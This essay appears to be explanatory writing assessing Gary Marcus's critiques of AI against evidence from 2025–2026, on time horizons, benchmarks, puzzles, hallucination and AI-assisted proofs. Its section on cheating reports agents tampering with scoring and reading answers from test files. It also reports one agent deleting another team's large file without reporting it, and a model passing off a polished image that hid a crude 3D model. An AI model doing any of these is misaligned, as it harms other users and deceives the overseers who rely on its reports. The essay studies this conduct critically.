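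METR treats models' occasional failures on trivial tasks as a nuisance in fitting the curve, but Marcus sees them as the main concern, because a system that sometimes fails at something trivial is hard to trust with anything. People also fail trivial tasks, between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 times according to research METR cites. The relevant comparison would be how often models fail such tasks and how much harm their failures do, and a time horizon doesn't measure either.

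Another reason the values at 95% and 99% are fragile is that several of them fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that a task's difficulty for AI hardly depends on how long it takes a human. Within that range, a slight change in a model's ability could move its horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

Kwa wrote that a proper measurement at 99% would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfairly scored. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Without enough diversity, Kwa added, testers could miss the kind of task that the AI would fail in actual use. This is close to Marcus's argument about outliers, and it means METR's graph cannot settle the dispute about them.

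### The trillion-pound baby

Marcus also objected to extending the line into the future, which he calls the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in its first four months, but it won't keep doubling at that rate until college. He suggested that AI might run short of energy or chips, or that methods which work for code might not carry over to problems where no program can verify the answer.

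Marcus is right that a trend alone doesn't guarantee future progress, and small disagreements about its shape can change forecasts substantially. Kwa notes that in one well-known forecasting model, changing one assumption about whether growth speeds up can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

The analogy is flawed because a baby's weight has physical limits, whereas a time horizon is only the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time. An AI that could do everything people can do, however long it took them, would never reach such a length, so its horizon would be infinite. Kwa regards this as a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential. The horizon could therefore keep rising, or stop being meaningful, without AI needing unlimited resources.

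People who extrapolate from METR's graph have also been too cautious lately. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as the upper end of her likely range. By March, she already thought this forecast was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November, METR reported a horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, although the new tasks make the comparison inexact.

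### Tests closer to real work

Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic. METR concedes much of this. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs depend on other people and on knowledge of prior context. In METR's follow-up work, scores dropped substantially when it judged the quality of the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

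Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. He estimated METR-style 80% horizons from the models' scores on a broad index of benchmarks. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found for the same models in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he estimated 26.7 hours, compared with roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

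These ratios are less damaging to METR than they look, because the long horizons are Naam's conversions, not METR's measurements. Some real requests may also be impossible to fulfil. If more than a fifth were impossible at every length, no model could reach 80% at any length. Still, these problems alone can't easily explain such a large gap, and the gap supports Marcus's view that success on tidy software tasks overstates what the models can do unsupervised.

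Marcus made one testable prediction, which was that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built this test from real freelance jobs. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The score is the percentage of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

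Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives no score for Mythos, but it covers other models from 2026:

| Model | Projects done at least as well as the professional |
|---|---|
| Best model at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

If Mythos was no better at this work than Fable 5, Marcus's upper figure was right, but his guess of under 10% may or may not have been. The best score has also risen more than sixfold in less than a year, so on this test, too, the success rate has been low but has improved rapidly.

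The index supports the 2025 critique more directly. Its designers tried to calculate time horizons from it but couldn't, because the models did no worse on projects that took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

The index also shows that automatic scoring can overrate a model. An AI judge that the Center had calibrated on older models gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the human judges' figure. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured, but a judge had to open the 3D file to notice this.

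In November the research group Epoch AI gave six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

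## Language models, from GPT-3's mistakes to the Riemann hypothesis

Marcus and Ernest Davis (2020) asked GPT-3 to continue a short story. In the story, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. You have a cold and can't smell it, but you are thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." They published this answer in MIT Technology Review, along with other failures of biological, physical and social reasoning, as evidence that the model had a poor grasp of reality.

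Many of these failures disappeared in the next model. In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander (2022) gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right. On six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, he scored the newer version 4.5 out of 6. In one answer, the thirsty narrator this time only took a sip, to find out whether grape juice spoiled the taste. Alexander also tried similar questions, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and saw no sign that it had. Later, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed.

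Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that fixing particular errors had not removed their cause, which he took to be the lack of any "cognitive models of the world". He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. He argued in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that each model could solve more reasoning problems than the last, and that nothing in this record showed where the improvement would stop. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, though few people would conclude from the child's errors that a five-year-old's brain is the wrong kind of system.

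Davis found a flaw in Alexander's test. Alexander had retried only the questions that GPT-3 got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed any that the newer version had started to fail. Because GPT-3's answers varied from one attempt to the next, the test could also show a gain where there was none. A model that answers every question correctly half the time would get about three out of six failed questions right on a retry without having changed. When Davis reran the full set from the 2020 article, he found fewer absurd answers, but the gain was much smaller than Alexander's test had suggested, and some answers had gotten worse.

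Another worry was that OpenAI was patching individual errors. *Is OpenAI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, describes a question about a meaningless correlation that GPT-3 once answered with elaborate nonsense. GPT-3 later gave the same sensible sentence every time.

Both sides expected new models to make fewer mistakes and critics to keep finding some, so neither result could settle the dispute. A better test would use questions chosen in advance and kept out of the training data, run each one several times, and count new failures as well as corrected ones. To test Marcus's explanation, it would also have to make problems less like familiar examples without changing their rules.

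### Apple's puzzles

Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did something close to this in *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The others involved swapping checkers along a row, ferrying pairs of people across a river under restrictions, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

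The researchers made each puzzle harder by adding discs, checkers, people or blocks, which made the solutions longer without changing the rules. A tower of *n* discs needs at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven discs and 255 for eight.

Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain puzzle size the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Marcus reported in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do* that leading models solved the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs less than 80% of the time and almost never solved it with eight. Mirzadeh told him that the models still failed when the researchers supplied the method. Marcus considered this the same weakness he had found in 1998. He granted that many people also fail with eight discs, but said we invented computers to do such tasks reliably.

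A sudden collapse doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost the method, though. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete seven discs 28% of the time and eight discs only 8%. The river puzzle is better evidence for Marcus. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on a five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The Apple researchers suggested that larger river puzzles might be rare on the web, and therefore in the training data.

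Critics raised three objections. Alex Lawsen made all of them in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a note he wrote partly as a joke with Claude as co-author:

- **Output limits.** The models could write at most 64,000 tokens (word-fragments). If each move takes ten, the list for 13 discs is already too long. This can't explain the failures at eight discs, where the list would take about 2,500.
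- **Unsolvable puzzles.** With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the river crossing has no solution, yet the study counted these cases as failures. This objection is plainly correct, but it doesn't affect the failure at three pairs.
- **No access to code.** The models had to write out every move. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they wrote one that worked.

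Later results were mixed. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that reasoning models still had trouble with towers of around eight discs, but solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable versions. The river-crossing result weakens the best evidence for Marcus's explanation. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disc tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Their system gave a small language model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time, and took a vote among several answers at each step. They succeeded because this setup made up for the model's occasional errors.

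### How often current models go wrong

Answers to ordinary questions can't be checked against a list of legal moves. The best-known fault of language models on such questions is hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or made up. How often a model hallucinates depends heavily on the questions and on whether it may decline to answer, so no single rate describes a model. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that its o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly on a test of obscure facts. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right but only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer about half. A score that counted only correct answers would have ranked o4-mini higher.

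Overconfidence remains part of Marcus's case. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026), in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite an experiment in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources. People often withheld judgement when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models tended to give a confident verdict. The paper also cites medical tests in which models answered correctly even when key information was missing, but their answers became unstable after small changes to the questions. The medical result is direct evidence for the claim about outliers, since a model that doesn't need the patient's information is presumably relying on some other pattern, which may not hold elsewhere.

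In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes cheating results for 20 models. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, assigned to free space in storage shared by several teams, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

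The rates below are averages over 25 scenarios. The rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

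Cheating is a different fault from failing on outliers, because an agent that finds a loophole may understand the task perfectly well, and the scenarios are ordinary jobs. The wide range also suggests that the fault depends on how developers train their models and is not a fixed property of neural networks.

Cheating supports Marcus's complaint that test scores exaggerate what models can do. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audits 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the testing system's files. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating, but even under the strictest wording, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

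The harm such faults do outside tests is harder to establish. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% (121 cases) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. This is the pattern Marcus warns about, in which most errors do little harm and a few do a great deal. But nobody knows how many tasks went well, and people are more likely to post about disasters, so these figures cannot give a failure rate.

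### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The strongest evidence against Marcus comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. A smooth formula approximates the number of primes below *x*, and the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of *x*. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasters on the website Metaculus had recently expected a proof around 2035.

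Alpöge published 17 million lines of code in Lean, with no readable paper. Lean is a language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. This is a form of formal verification, in which a program checks that a proof or piece of code meets an exact specification. In Lean, a small program called the kernel rejects any step that does not follow from the axioms and earlier results, so the kernel is the part that must be trustworthy.

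The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people care about, so verifying the proof took more than running the kernel. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities describe four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. The communities declared "full confidence" in it within a day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately confirmed that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

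Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but said it did not mean that AGI had arrived. He argued that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. The work had also depended on Lean and Mathlib, which have few equivalents in medicine or business. He thought the 250,000-page proof was hardly elegant and had yet to introduce any new technique. The episode reminded him of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 through brute force that "didn't generalize to all that much else".

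The page count in Marcus's post was wrong, but the error came from Alpöge, who had given the figure and admitted the day after the post that it was a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real length was about 60,000 pages. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

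The proof is still hard to understand. Rubinstein's guide to it is 265 pages long and leaves 13 of the necessary steps as unproved assumptions. Mathematicians have good reason to want more than a certificate of correctness, but how hard a proof is to read doesn't affect whether it is reliable.

Marcus was right about Alpöge's contribution. Alpöge says, in an account Mowshowitz quotes, that he had the idea of combining two approaches and steered the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. But other results have needed much less guidance. OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

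In December an Anthropic model solved the decades-old invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved way of transforming vectors) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. The model constructed an operator that does not. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the proof takes five pages. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) credits the model with the result, and Anthropic's researchers with confirming it and improving the presentation. Three separate checkers accepted the Lean version. A model working largely alone can therefore find a short proof of a famous result, although this doesn't show that it could have proved the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge.

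These results also weaken an argument Marcus made earlier in 2026. He and his co-authors had played down AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems may have stayed open only because they were obscure, which the Riemann hypothesis is not. They also thought the solutions mostly recombined known techniques. That may also be true of the new proofs, but recombination that settles questions experts had failed to answer for decades is a powerful form of generalization. The training data contained many of the ingredients of the proofs, but not the proofs themselves.

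The comparison with Deep Blue fits the task better than it fits the model. Formal mathematics, like chess, has exact rules and an unambiguous test of success. But Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers medical questions.

### Why a checker changes the arithmetic

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, a model gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If nobody checks the steps and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is:

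0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, or 37%

Now suppose a model has only a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, but a perfect checker recognizes a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in 500 independent tries is:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993, or 99%

The second model is wrong 99 times in 100, but its user almost always ends up with a correct answer and knows which one it is. The failed tries use computing time but don't mislead anyone. If a checker catches each of the first model's wrong steps and the model gets one more try at it, the chance of completing all 100 steps rises from 37% to 99%.

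Reliability matters less in mathematics than in driving, where a car can't discard its failed attempts. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how often its model failed. The failure rate would help readers judge how costly the method is and whether it might work elsewhere, but it doesn't affect whether the verified proofs are correct.

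Both of the second calculation's assumptions can fail. If a problem is beyond the model's abilities, all 500 tries may go wrong for the same reason. A checker can then keep a failure from passing as a success, but the outlier problem remains. The checker may also be imperfect. If it wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, 500 tries will produce about five correct solutions and five false ones, and the user can't tell them apart. Models that learn to exploit the checker make this worse. In Kouremetis's audit, 37% of the passes involved cheating.

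Good checkers are scarce outside mathematics. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, calls pure mathematics the "absolute best case", because a theorem is already an exact specification and mathematicians have examined the famous ones for decades. In most other work, somebody has to write the specification first, which can take more work than doing the job itself. Kruer says a typical processor project has about three times as many engineers specifying and testing the design as creating it.

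In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, makes much the same distinction. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". But he thinks this includes making better AI. If he is right, the work most likely to narrow the gap between AI's performance on verifiable and unverifiable tasks is itself verifiable.
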